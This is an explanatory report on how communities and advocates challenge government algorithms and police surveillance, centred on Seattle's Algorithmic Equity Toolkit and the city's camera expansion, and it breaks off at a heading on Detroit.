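# How communities challenge government algorithms: toolkits, action research and results

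## Government algorithms and research done with the people they affect

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or helps officials make them. Public agencies use such systems to pick out benefit claims for investigation, set hours of home care for disabled people, rate the risk that a child will be harmed, and direct police patrols. Some use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. Others use a scoring formula short enough to fit on a sheet of paper. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a Center for Democracy and Technology report on American public benefits, includes both kinds in its definition and lists harms ranging from ruined credit to preventable death.

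People affected by government algorithms have been challenging them for more than a decade, usually with help from legal aid lawyers, community groups or university researchers. Some of these alliances have produced toolkits, which are reusable worksheets, questions, guides or exercises that let people without technical training examine a system and press officials about it. The toolkits draw on participatory design, which began among factory workers in Scandinavia, and participatory action research, which began among the rural poor in Latin America.

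### A housing claim under review

Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes in the United Kingdom pay their rent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an algorithm to mark some claims as high risk, meaning that the payment may be wrong through fraud or honest error. Officials then review those claims. When the DWP extended the algorithm to all Housing Benefit claimants, it cited a pilot in which two-thirds of high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch later obtained the figures for three years of ordinary use. According to its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), only one-third of reviewed claimants were receiving the wrong amount. Some 200,000 people were reviewed although their claims were correct, and these needless checks cost about £4.4 million.

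The software in this example produces a risk score, a number or category that ranks people or places by a predicted outcome. An official, not the software, stops payments, and the claimant usually sees only the official.

That is one reason people often do not know that an agency has used an algorithm on them. The DWP also scores almost a million requests a year for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and uses automation to choose whose Universal Credit it will re-examine. Those claimants have to send in documents with minimal explanation, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. The same group had earlier counted 540,000 benefit applicants who were secretly given fraud risk scores by local councils, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used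 by councils*.

Having a person involved in a decision can even weaken the claimant's legal position. Big Brother Watch's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* describes how British protections for automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, and how agencies cite a human reviewer as evidence that the protections do not apply, though the reviewer may have little influence on the decision.

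People who do suspect a program may still fail to find out how it works. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) gives the example of MiDAS, a system that Michigan launched about 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. MiDAS had an error rate of 93 percent and denied benefits to tens of thousands of people who qualified for them, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes. Ten years later, Tony Paris, a lawyer who had represented claimants, still did not know whether the legal teams had ever seen the formal algorithm. The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba told Feathers that people who cannot pinpoint the reason for a cut to their benefits cannot challenge it.

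### Trade unions and participatory design

In the 1970s Scandinavian unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union worked with government researchers to study the new technology. According to *Participatory design* (2024), a review of 88 articles, the project led to proposals for better planning systems on the shop floor, changes in how the shop floor organised its work, and a textbook that taught union members about planning, control and data processing. The textbook is probably the closest forerunner of today's toolkits, because it taught workers enough to argue about a system they had not chosen.

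Participatory design grew out of projects like this one. It means designing a tool together with the people who will use it or live with its effects. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) lists mutual learning as one of participatory design's core principles, meaning that designers study how people work now while users learn what the technology could do for them. Early practitioners also believed that a computer should be a tool for skilled workers to use, whereas conventional designers treated the worker as one component of a system.

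UTOPIA, one of the best-known union projects, produced a legal agreement backed by trade union authority. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that the union made participation meaningful because its power did not depend on the institution it was trying to influence. An employer who disliked the workers' proposals would still have to bargain with them.

As the method spread, it lost its ties to unions. According to *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), later Scandinavian projects kept the values of the early ones but concentrated on how organisations use computers, and the tradition adapted as attention moved from employees to customers. Pandey and Saxena argue that in North America a political project became a design technique. When an agency runs a workshop with benefit claimants today, no union represents them, and they cannot strike or take their claim to another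 agency. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) see limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI, and warn that agencies may borrow its methods for "pseudo-participation".

### Participatory action research

The second tradition comes from social science. In 1946 the psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote that "research that produces nothing but books will not suffice", and described a circle of planning, action and fact-finding about the result. *Community-academic partnerships in HIV-related research*, a literature review, treats this as the start of action research.

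Orlando Fals-Borda, a Colombian sociologist, and others objected to their profession's habit of collecting what poor communities knew, publishing it and leaving. They favoured participatory action research, in which the affected people help set the question, gather the evidence and act on it. Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator, developed a similar approach while teaching adults to read. In his "culture circles" of the 1960s, farm labourers learned to read and examined the causes of their poverty in the same sessions. *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1970) contrasts this with the ordinary classroom, which it describes as a teacher depositing facts in passive pupils. Freire strongly influenced popular education, which is group learning that starts from the participants' own experience and aims at collective action.

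The research runs in a cycle of question, evidence, action and reflection. Suppose several tenants on an estate have had to prove their income twice in a year. They settle on a question, such as who gets picked for review, and collect letters and dates from their neighbours. They take the pattern to the council and ask what triggers a review. Then they meet again, discuss what they learned from the council's answer or silence, and choose the next question, perhaps with a lawyer present. A professor who joins the tenants can easily end up running the meeting. *African Primary Care Research*, an introduction to the method for health workers, stresses working with people rather than on them, which requires deliberate attention to hierarchy within the group.

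Participatory design starts with something to build, while participants in action research start with a problem and may well conclude that nobody should build a system to address it.

### Arnstein's ladder

The usual measure of how much say participants have comes from American city planning of the 1960s. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein drew on experience as chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Arnstein defined participation as the redistribution of power, called participation without it "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and set out a ladder of eight rungs.

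| Rung | Group | What residents get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full managerial power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of the seats where decisions happen |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The ability to negotiate trade-offs with officials |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A right to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that they count |
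| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information that flows one way, from officials |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Treatment of their own supposed failings |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | A place on a rubber-stamp committee |

Arnstein's example of consultation at its worst is a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a plan that residents had no part in writing. Officials ran the meeting alone, told the crowd that its size was an example of participation in planning, and asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic. In a Denver consultation, by contrast, planners began by assuming that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up new credit institutions instead. Residents on a low rung of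 Arnstein's ladder can therefore sometimes bring about change, but they have no way to insist on it.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, because real life might have 150 rungs and neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. Writers on AI still use it. *The Right to AI* (2025) places ordinary AI practice on the informing or consultation rungs at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the middle rungs when they come without any enforceable right of influence.

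### Being consulted and contesting

When an agency consults people, it chooses the subject and the timing, and decides what to do with the answers. In contestation, the people affected take the initiative. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for explicit demands that people direct at those responsible for a system. A claimant who learns how to fill in a form to avoid a flag is getting round the system rather than contesting it. Consultation and contestation can happen at the same public hearing, for example when a speaker invited to comment on a camera policy demands that the council cancel the cameras. Successful contestation does not always move people up Arnstein's ladder, since plaintiffs can win their case and still have no part in choosing what replaces the software.

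Public comment, spoken at a hearing or sent in writing, takes the least effort, but nobody is bound to act on it. A public records request is stronger in principle because it is a legal demand for documents. Every American state and many national governments have a law allowing such requests. Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, asked agencies about a fraud-scoring product from Pondera Solutions. Many agencies never replied, which is illegal. Some sent contracts that called for validation tests of the software but withheld the test results as proprietary or confidential.

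An audit examines how a system affects different groups of people, so auditors need its data, outputs or scoring logic. In a community-led audit, the affected group helps choose the questions and supplies evidence. The idea is older than the software. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), the organisers of early discrimination audits valued their partnerships with community groups as highly as their published reports.

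Lawsuits can force an agency to disclose what it has refused to release, and most of what lawyers know about MiDAS came out through them. American plaintiffs often rely on due process, the constitutional rule that government must give notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something a person is entitled to. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) analyses a decade of such suits over public benefits and stresses the human toll when agencies adopt these tools without effective notice, input, oversight and accountability. Press coverage reaches people who didn't know there was anything to contest. Challengers often combine these routes. For Housing Benefit, Big Brother Watch got the figures from the department and *The Guardian* published the story.

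### How a surveillance ordinance works

Communities can use most of these routes only after an agency has a system in use. A surveillance ordinance, a city law on surveillance technology, moves the debate to when the agency is buying the technology. American police departments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars in federal anti-terrorism grants on surveillance equipment, usually without public debate, according to *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts. The ACLU, a national civil rights organisation, offers cities a model law.

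The ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) requires a city agency to get the council's approval before it seeks money for a surveillance technology, acquires it, puts it to a new use or agrees to share its data. The agency must first publish an impact report explaining how the technology works, what it costs and how it could harm civil liberties, and a use policy setting out the permitted uses and the rules for keeping and sharing data. Both must be on the city's website for at least 21 days before the public hearing. The council may approve the request only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no community will suffer a disparate impact. Equipment the city already owns goes through the same process, and the city must stop using it if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving the documents. Each year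 the agency reports on use, complaints and costs, and the council can order it to stop using the technology.

The model law lets any person sue over a violation and recover legal fees after winning. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the US association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), notes that only several of the city laws create a means of enforcement, though almost all require a vote by elected officials. The digital rights group EFF warns that a council can become a rubber stamp unless the law makes clear that approval is not the default. By 2026, according to the ACLU of Georgia, 26 cities with nearly 18 million residents had adopted such laws.

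The hearing counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the council decides after hearing from residents. The model law's community advisory committee amounts to placation, because it advises but has no vote. The right to sue gives residents more power than either. These laws bind only city bodies, so they don't cover a state formula for care hours.

### Four levels of result

People can win back what a system took from them while the system carries on, or see it shut down and get nothing for themselves. Pi and colleagues, who studied 43 contested systems, therefore sort outcomes into four levels, and these make it possible to compare a toolkit in Seattle with a lawsuit in Arkansas:

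- Relief for individuals: particular people get restored benefits, a corrected decision or compensation.
- Change or withdrawal of the system: the agency alters the software or abandons it, meaning that those in charge decide to stop building or using it.
- Change of law or policy: new rules reach beyond the one system.
- Little or nothing: the agency makes a symbolic or procedural gesture, or nobody enforces the change that the challengers won.

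One dispute over an algorithm can affect its use, the decisions already made with it, and the law. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades, and the students received corrected grades. In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provisions under which police in the state of Hesse had used a data analysis system. Reports of such results need dates, because agencies can take years to carry out a court order, and a system that one agency abandons can reappear in another form.

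## Seattle: the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

Seattle passed the first American surveillance ordinance in 2013 and a much stronger one in 2017, after a campaign by the ACLU of Washington, the civil rights organisation's state branch. The 2017 law let residents comment on police cameras, licence plate readers and similar equipment before the city council voted on them. To help residents work out what to ask, researchers began working with the ACLU and other local organisations in March 2019 on a set of paper tools, which they released in May 2020 as the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit.

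### What the 2017 ordinance requires

*An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates*, a 2021 paper by the toolkit's makers, Krafft, Young and colleagues, describes how Seattle reviews surveillance technologies. The city publishes a master list of the technologies and a surveillance impact report on each one. City staff and a Community Surveillance Working Group contribute to each report. The group's members represent local communities and evaluate what the technology would mean for race and social justice. Residents can comment at public events. The council then reviews the report and decides whether to approve the technology. Like the advisory committee in the ACLU's model law, the working group can object on the record but has no vote.

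Three of the toolkit's makers, P. M. Krafft, Meg Young and Michael Katell, had already studied how city staff carried out the law. Staff did not consider any technology on their list algorithmic, although several used machine learning to read text in images or match faces. They thought about what data the equipment collected and who might see it. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) uses the licence plate reader to show what this approach misses. The device looks like a camera, and a privacy review would cover how long the police keep its pictures. But it also contains software that finds the plate in the picture, converts it to text and checks it against a list of wanted vehicles. Some readers do not detect which state issued the plate, so the police could mistake a driver from Arizona for one from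 Pennsylvania with a similar plate number.

Other cities had the same problem with definitions. In New York, the mayor set up a task force on automated decision systems, but it struggled to agree on what counted as one. Several members were so dissatisfied that they wrote a shadow report, in which they also criticized how little community groups were involved.

### From city staff to community organisers

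The researchers, who worked together as the Critical Platform Studies Group, first designed the toolkit for government. In January 2019 they planned a guide to help policymakers recognise algorithmic systems, plus a checklist of red flags. This made sense because city staff help write the impact reports and had just overlooked the algorithms in their own equipment. The ACLU of Washington, which became a formal partner in February, wanted something else. It had told the researchers the year before that it needed technical experts to support its campaigns.

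In June the researchers asked the ACLU how it did advocacy and what would help its organising. Its answer led them to change the toolkit's intended users from officials to community organisers and activists. Small groups from the partner organisations then described how much they could do about algorithmic systems and what would support their work. The ordinance gave residents a comment period, so the team decided to write for the people who would speak in it. A guide for staff would have worked only if staff chose to examine their own purchases, while the organisers were already trying to get answers.

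Two other organisations took part throughout the summer. Densho preserves the history of the Japanese Americans whom the United States imprisoned during the Second World War, and campaigns against state violence. CAIR-WA, the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, defends the civil liberties of Muslims. The eScience Institute, a data science centre at the University of Washington, hosted the project for ten weeks. According to the institute, CAIR-WA was concerned about the unfair tracking of Muslim Americans, and Densho was concerned about how to explain algorithmic bias to people without technical training. After meeting both organisations, the team concentrated on surveillance, including face recognition software and smart electricity meters.

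The new users could not work with a checklist. To tick a box saying that a vendor has tested its software, a person has to know whether it has, and many of the activists knew very little about government technology. So the team turned the checklist into questions that activists could ask someone else. An earlier idea was to have residents rate a system as low, medium or high risk by answering yes-or-no questions. It was modelled on environmental law, where agencies issue a "negative declaration" when they expect a project to do no significant harm. Katell and colleagues saw a danger in that model, because wealthier neighbourhoods had learned to use environmental reviews to stop housing they disliked.

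In July, participants told the team that the drafts were still too technical. Data scientists who reviewed the same drafts wanted full and correct descriptions of concepts such as classification and clustering, but such descriptions easily overwhelmed the community members. The team sided mostly with the community members and moved from explaining machine learning to asking about the setting where people use it, for example whether operators learn how accurate the system is.

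The three paid panels met in August. One consisted of race and social justice activists, one of immigrants' rights activists, and one of activists for formerly incarcerated people. Each panel told the team which parts of the draft were most and least useful and what to change. The panellists wanted to read about the effects of the draft's example technologies and to see where in the process a person makes a decision. They also asked for advice on taking action and finding organisations to join. The team then shortened the toolkit so that people could use it in the field, and devoted more space to discussing harm.

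The panels brought in people with direct experience of surveillance, but by then the ACLU had decided who the toolkit was for and the July sessions had set its tone. According to the eScience Institute's account, the team also did not have time to meet every organisation in the ACLU's coalition, so some community voices had more influence than others.

The summer draft included an online demonstration that used celebrity photographs to show how face recognition software produces false matches. The team worried that users would conclude that face recognition would be acceptable once it was accurate. The published toolkit does not include the demonstration. Over the winter, a second grant from the ACLU paid for a graphic designer, and the team added a worksheet and a map of terms and tested the pages with screen readers for blind users. The team found no money for translation, a serious gap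 in a toolkit that immigrants' rights activists had helped to revise.

### Questions an official can answer

The researchers and their partners discussed at length how hard the questions should be to answer. Scholars of algorithmic fairness have identified conflicts that may have no solution. For example, a police force could make face recognition equally accurate for all racial groups by collecting more photographs of the groups it recognises badly, but this would put those groups under closer surveillance. If a resident at a public hearing asked an official how to achieve equal accuracy without the added surveillance, the official would have no useful answer.

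The partners wanted difficult questions about performance and oversight that an official could answer if the agency had done its work, rather than questions meant to "stump" officials. If an official cannot say whether anyone has tested a system, a resident can take that specific fact to the council. Krafft and colleagues also give a political reason. They wanted community groups to get the information and reach their own position, and they did not think it was their place to decide in advance that a city should ban face recognition.

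An agency may competently answer every question about a system that residents still find intolerable. The ACLU of Washington acknowledges this limit in the introduction to the published questionnaire, where it says that some systems may be too invasive or risky by design and that this is reason enough to reject them.

### The four parts, applied to a fraud score

Suppose an agency wants to buy a program that scores benefit claims for fraud and sends the highest-scoring ones to investigators. An organiser in a claimants' group hears about the plan and opens the toolkit.

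The flowchart is a sheet of yes-or-no questions for deciding whether a technology is an automated decision system. The organiser first considers whether the program records input data or does something in response to it. It does, because it processes claim forms. Another question is whether the technology makes guesses, predictions or suggestions, or helps people make them, and a fraud score is a prediction. Others cover finding patterns or identifying traits in the data, and drawing on other records such as databases, government statistics or social media profiles. The organiser answers yes to these too, since the program compares each claim with past cases, and concludes that the program is "probably" an automated decision system. The organiser then moves on to the worksheet and the questionnaire.

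The flowchart has two other possible results. The technology could be a surveillance tool but is probably not an automated decision system, or it is probably neither. Krafft and colleagues kept the results vague on purpose so that users would examine borderline cases. Even some uses of Microsoft Excel can qualify as automated decision systems. They also avoided words such as "see", which appear in other flowcharts about AI, because a person looking for a machine that sees or thinks would overlook a spreadsheet that ranks claimants.

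**The system map** is a diagram that connects developers, agencies, community members and the parts of a system, with short definitions. In the example, the details on a claim form are input data. They become recorded data once the program stores them, and a database is an organised collection of recorded data. The most useful definition for the organiser is that of an automated decision system, which the ACLU of Washington defines as any computerised system or process that aims to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making". The program meets this definition because it aids an investigator's decision. The organiser can point this out to an official who may object that the program decides nothing because an investigator looks at every case.

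On the worksheet, the organiser fills in blanks about the program's origins, purposes and effects, using guesses and whatever is easy to find online. The worksheet separates the differing accounts of the vendor, the agency and the people affected. The organiser might write that the vendor promises savings, that the agency describes the program as help for overworked investigators, and that claimants in another county have had payments stopped without a reason. The organiser then lists ways somebody could misuse the system, such as the agency passing the scores to landlords or the police. Krafft and colleagues included this exercise because vendors often exaggerate what their products do, and governments tend to talk about the best outcomes rather than the misuses. The organiser can then file a public records request for the information needed to fill the remaining blanks.

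**The questionnaire.** The last part is a double-sided sheet of questions for government employees, elected officials and vendors. Some are about technical failure, when a system does not work as intended. The rest are about social failure, the injustice that can result when it works exactly as intended. Applied to the fraud score, seven of the questions might be used like this:

| Subject of the question | What the organiser is after |
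| --- | --- |
| Independent testing, apart from the manufacturer's claims | A test by someone with nothing to gain from the sale |
| Performance in the place of use | Results for this agency's claimants, rather than another state's |
| Training of staff to notice and correct errors | Whether an investigator knows how often the score is wrong |
| Community oversight of errors and outcomes | Whether claimants' groups see the figures after launch |
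| Auditing of the data for discriminatory practices | Whether past investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods |
| Use of the data for new purposes | Whether details from a benefit claim will reach other agencies |
| Checks that the system serves only its stated purpose | Who would notice if it did not |

The question about discriminatory practices is the most fundamental. If investigators used to visit some neighbourhoods more than others, the agency's records will contain more fraud from those neighbourhoods. A program that learns from these records will give people who live there higher scores, and investigators will visit them again. Fixing software errors would not solve this, because the program would be reproducing the records accurately.

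The toolkit's makers cut back the questions on privacy and data security because Seattle's policies on both were already four years old. A group using the questionnaire in another city should probably restore those questions.

### How often a flag is right

An official can answer the question about independent testing truthfully and still mislead. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the program flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones.

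The program catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 4,950 people. Of its 5,850 flags, therefore, only about 15 percent are correct. An investigator who checked them all would clear more than five honest people for every fraud.

The official could still tell a hearing that the program is 95 percent accurate, because it correctly flags 900 frauds and leaves alone 94,050 honest claimants, which makes 94,950 correct results out of 100,000. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99 percent accurate. The organiser should ask what share of the people flagged had committed fraud, and how many honest people the program flagged.

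The answer depends heavily on how common fraud is. The same program, with the same error rates, gives very different results for different groups of 100,000 claimants:

| Claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 900 | 4,950 | 15 percent |
| 2.7 percent | 2,430 | 4,865 | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67 percent |

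This is why the toolkit has a separate question about how well a program performs where it is used. A vendor can test a program on a group with a high rate of fraud, accurately report that two-thirds of its flags are right, and sell it to an agency where most flags will be wrong. In Britain, Housing Benefit flags were right only half as often in ordinary use as in the pilot. This could be because errors were less common among the wider group of claimants, or because the software worked less well on people outside the pilot.

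### The survey and the pilot

The makers evaluated the toolkit twice. In the summer of 2019 they surveyed nine people from the ACLU, Densho, CAIR-WA and grassroots civil rights groups before and after the participants read a draft. Before reading it, three said they had a limited understanding of automated decision systems, three a basic one and three an advanced one, according to the eScience Institute. All three in the advanced group were leaders of civil rights organisations, while two-thirds of the activists said their understanding was limited.

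Afterwards, most participants said the toolkit had improved their knowledge significantly or substantially. They also felt slightly more comfortable testifying in public about such systems. The vast majority rated the draft's examples of government technology three out of five for ease of understanding. Many were confused about when and how to use the toolkit, because the team had imagined residents using it at public hearings but hadn't said so in the draft. The team moved the harder material to an appendix and clarified the identification guide, which later became the flowchart.

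The survey is good evidence of faults in the draft toolkit but weak evidence of its benefit. It had nine respondents, most of them from organisations that were helping to design the toolkit. They reported their own understanding, and nobody watched them testify. The small gain in comfort matters more than the large gain in knowledge because the team had built the toolkit to help people speak to officials. People's comfort was also affected by their experience of testifying, which they could not get from reading a document.

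The pilot took place on Zoom in June 2020, a month after the release, during a regular meeting of the ACLU's coalition. Members new to the materials spent an hour with them. The team introduced each of the four parts in less than a minute. Participants then thought aloud as they applied the parts to one of three technologies: a risk assessment that courts use before trial, Clearview AI's face recognition app, or a Covid contact-tracing app from a local university.

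Krafft and colleagues report that participants with very different technical backgrounds found the materials accessible and easy to use. Most found the questionnaire very useful for their policy work. Others were surprised by how many technologies the flowchart led them to count as automated decision systems. Two people campaigning on state legislation said the toolkit would inform their work, and one planned to share it.

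The pilot shows that people already active in civil rights campaigns can learn the four parts in an hour when the makers are on the call and the technologies are chosen in advance. A claimant working alone on a system that the agency has barely described faces a much harder task. Neither the survey nor the pilot involved an official, so neither can show how officials respond to the questions or whether the answers change a decision. To find out, researchers would have to follow groups that used the toolkit at real hearings and compare them with groups that did not.

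### Uses since 2020

When it released the toolkit, the ACLU of Washington (2020) invited people to adapt it and to write in about how they had used it. No published account shows anyone using it to challenge a particular agency decision, in Seattle or elsewhere. The closest evidence is that the two state campaigners in the pilot said they intended to use it. Others may have used it without leaving a record, since residents have no reason to credit a worksheet in a two-minute testimony and organisers seldom publish reports on their own preparation. But six years is long enough for a success to have left some trace, and there is no basis for crediting the toolkit with any change in an agency's actions.

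The toolkit was half of a larger effort, in which the ACLU of Washington also sought a state law requiring public oversight of any automated decision system that a government agency bought or used. Seattle's ordinance applies only to the city, and it covers surveillance technology, so a program that scores benefit claims could easily fall outside it. By 2019, Washington legislators had drafted a bill to require this wider oversight, HB 1655. The student team that read successive versions of it and of a companion bill on face recognition noticed their scope weakening over time. HB 1655 did not become law, and legislators were still proposing a bill on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

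The state did set up a work group to recommend changes in law and policy. Its terms, published by the state technology agency WaTech, reserve at least five seats for advocacy organisations that represent communities vulnerable to algorithmic bias. Those seats give the organisations a say earlier than a comment period would, but only over recommendations.

### Police cameras and the crime centre, 2024 to 2026

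The largest recent test of Seattle's oversight process concerns police cameras. In 2024 the council approved a pilot of cameras and a real-time crime centre, where analysts combine live video with other data and emergency communications. Bruce Harrell, then mayor, later proposed extending the cameras to more neighbourhoods. The Community Police Commission, a city body that passes on residents' concerns about policing, urged the council to decline because of what community members had told it, according to its January newsletter (CPC, 2026). The council approved the expansion in autumn 2025, according to *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (Sundberg, 2026). The commission, like the working group under the ordinance, could only advise the council.

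The opponents got further with the next mayor, Katie Wilson, who had campaigned against surveillance. Soon after taking office, she postponed the new cameras planned for Capitol Hill, a nightlife district, and for the streets around Garfield High School. Activists had asked the city to turn off every police camera. Wilson allowed installation near the stadiums but had those cameras running only during the World Cup matches that summer.

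Wilson also commissioned an audit from the Policing Project, a group at New York University, for about $500,000. The mayor's office said community groups had recommended the auditor, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Who's keeping an eye on Seattle's surveillance cameras* (2026). However, Barnett reported in *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026) that the police chief, Shon Barnes, had joined the project's advisory board in late 2025. Barnes stepped down in March 2026, after Wilson had chosen the project for the audit.

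That month, the police had published their own evidence. According to the Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026), which covered 220,000 responses to emergency calls over nine months, officers were three times more likely to arrest an offender when they worked with the crime centre's analysts. The department tested the programme where it is used, as the toolkit's questionnaire requires, but it was testing its own programme. The result also depends on which calls the analysts join. If they mostly help with serious crimes or crimes still in progress, the police would probably make more arrests in those cases even without cameras.

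The auditors published their report on 9 November 2026. According to *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help* (Barnett, 2026), they found "thin" evidence that surveillance of everyone in a public place helps the police solve or prevent crime. The department had reported that the crime centre assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped to close 10 of them. But it counted a case as assisted whenever an analyst took any action, such as checking one camera, even if the analyst learned nothing useful.

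The toolkit's partners had hoped residents could get this sort of answer. Somebody other than the police or the vendor had examined the evidence, found it weak, and shown how the department's figure overstated the system's value. The next day Wilson announced that the expansion would go ahead immediately. Wilson acknowledged that there had been no controlled experiment, but was convinced by conversations with officers and crime centre staff that the cameras helped, and by the argument that a short-staffed force needs all the help it can get. That position is defensible, because weak evidence of a benefit does not show that there is none. But it means that residents can show the evidence is weak without changing the decision.

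The auditors also looked at who could obtain the footage. The toolkit's makers had cut back their questions on this subject. Outsiders needed only a subpoena or a records request, which they could make anonymously and without giving a reason. Opponents feared that federal immigration officers would use footage to find people. Footage that the police kept for an investigation stayed indefinitely on a system belonging to Axon, which supplies the cameras. Wilson promised to shut the cameras down for at least 60 days if the city received a law enforcement request that it could not legally refuse.

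The auditors' most ambitious recommendation was that police get a warrant before searching old footage to trace a person's movements. Wilson left it out of the announcement, saying that Seattle police do not use the system that way. Policies to reduce the risk of abuse were four to six months away, according to *Seattle Mayor Expands Police Camera Surveillance Today, With No Privacy Safeguards* (Attanasio, 2026). The auditors had not examined cybersecurity or licence plate readers. The city had suspended its use of the readers earlier in the year to comply with a new state law, which gave opponents of surveillance a limit they had not obtained through the city's own process.

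Opponents meanwhile turned to the city budget. In August a divided council committee voted to move $250,000 from the Capitol Hill cameras to "community violence interruption ambassadors" (Guzman, *Seattle City Council considers diverting CCTV funds to community programs*, 2026). The next month the Community Not Cameras Coalition, whose members had helped elect Mayor Wilson, complained that the mayor's 2027 budget hid the cost of police surveillance and increased camera spending before any audit of the cameras' effectiveness was released. The activist outlet Through the Static published the complaint in *Seattle 2027 proposed budget hides surveillance costs* (2026).

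On 13 November, three days after Wilson's announcement, residents testified to the council about privacy. Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck had proposed holding back up to $400,000 for the expansion until the city adopted three rules. The first would require analysts to give a case number or a justification before using a camera, the second would set a similar requirement for licence plate readers, and the third would set criteria for connecting private cameras to the network. One resident said that, whatever people thought of surveillance, the proposal was "a simple, common sense accountability measure", according to KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026).

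These rules are similar in spirit to the toolkit's question about checks on a system's purpose, and the city seems to have lacked a ready answer to it. KIRO 7 asked the police how many searches were tied to a case or incident, and the department could not supply the figure before the story ran. Five days after the hearing and two days before the final budget vote, the council's package included money for the cameras, according to The Seattle Focal's *Seattle City Council Adds Millions to 2027 Budget* (2026).

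## Detroit and Oakland: police surveillance and community oversight

Residents of Seattle could comment on police cameras before the council voted on them. Detroit's police signed a contract for face recognition software in 2017 without public input or a council vote, so residents spent the following years arguing about a system the department already had. In Oakland, California, residents learned of a surveillance network while the city was still planning it. They got the council to cut it back, then won a law that requires a volunteer commission to review police technology before the council votes. Detroit and Oakland differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what legal power adds to organising.

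### The Digital Defense Playbook

Tawana Petty, a Detroit organiser who spent years opposing police face recognition, also belonged to Our Data Bodies, a group that studied how data collection affects people's ability to meet their basic needs. *Our Data Our Bodies* (Petty, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 135 in-depth interviews with residents of the most marginalised neighbourhoods in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. The group calls its method "storytelling as research", according to InterAccess, which keeps a database of such projects.

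The members always meant to turn the interviews into a popular education tool. According to Allied Media Projects, which supports the group, Tamika Lewis, the member in Charlotte, began compiling quick tips about data and algorithmic systems in 2017, inspired by interviewees and workshop participants. In Los Angeles, Mariella Saba was connecting conversations among campaigners against police spying and residents of Skid Row, a poor district in the city centre. Those conversations led to a framework for community defence called "Power Not Paranoia". Petty, Lewis and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, the member in London, then took drafts to an event outside their usual circles. The group published the result in 2018, in English and Spanish.

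The playbook's workshop guidelines let a local organiser lead a session without a technical expert, and its tip sheets condense advice for participants to take home. Reflection pieces and residents' stories show newcomers that other people have been through the same thing, and everyday analogies explain what happens when one institution passes a person's data to another. People who learn how much agencies know about them may simply become more frightened, so the "Power Not Paranoia" framework directs the discussion towards what they can do together.

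In a session based on the main questions in *Digital Defense Playbook* (Gangadharan, Saba and Petty, 2018), a woman might say that a hospital clerk seemed to know about her application for food aid, and a man might describe a police officer asking about an address he left years ago. The facilitator would draw the offices on a sheet of paper and ask the group which offices share records and how it feels to deal with them. The playbook gives both questions equal weight because it is meant to ease the emotional and physical toll of being profiled. The group would then discuss what would make its members safer. The playbook is also meant to "illuminate the differences between being safe and being secure". For example, a camera on every corner may make a street more secure without making the people on it feel safe.

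Seattle's toolkit prepares residents to question officials. The playbook is closer to Freire's culture circles, since residents can use it without an official present, and it suits people who have no hearing to attend. That also makes its effect hard to trace. Its makers found that the drafts resonated with engineers, academics and advocates who seldom worked on racial or economic justice. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the workshops affect the people they are for. No evidence links the workshops to any vote in Detroit. They probably contributed by letting organisers such as Petty hear dozens of residents explain what surveillance was like.

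### Project Green Light and the 2020 vote

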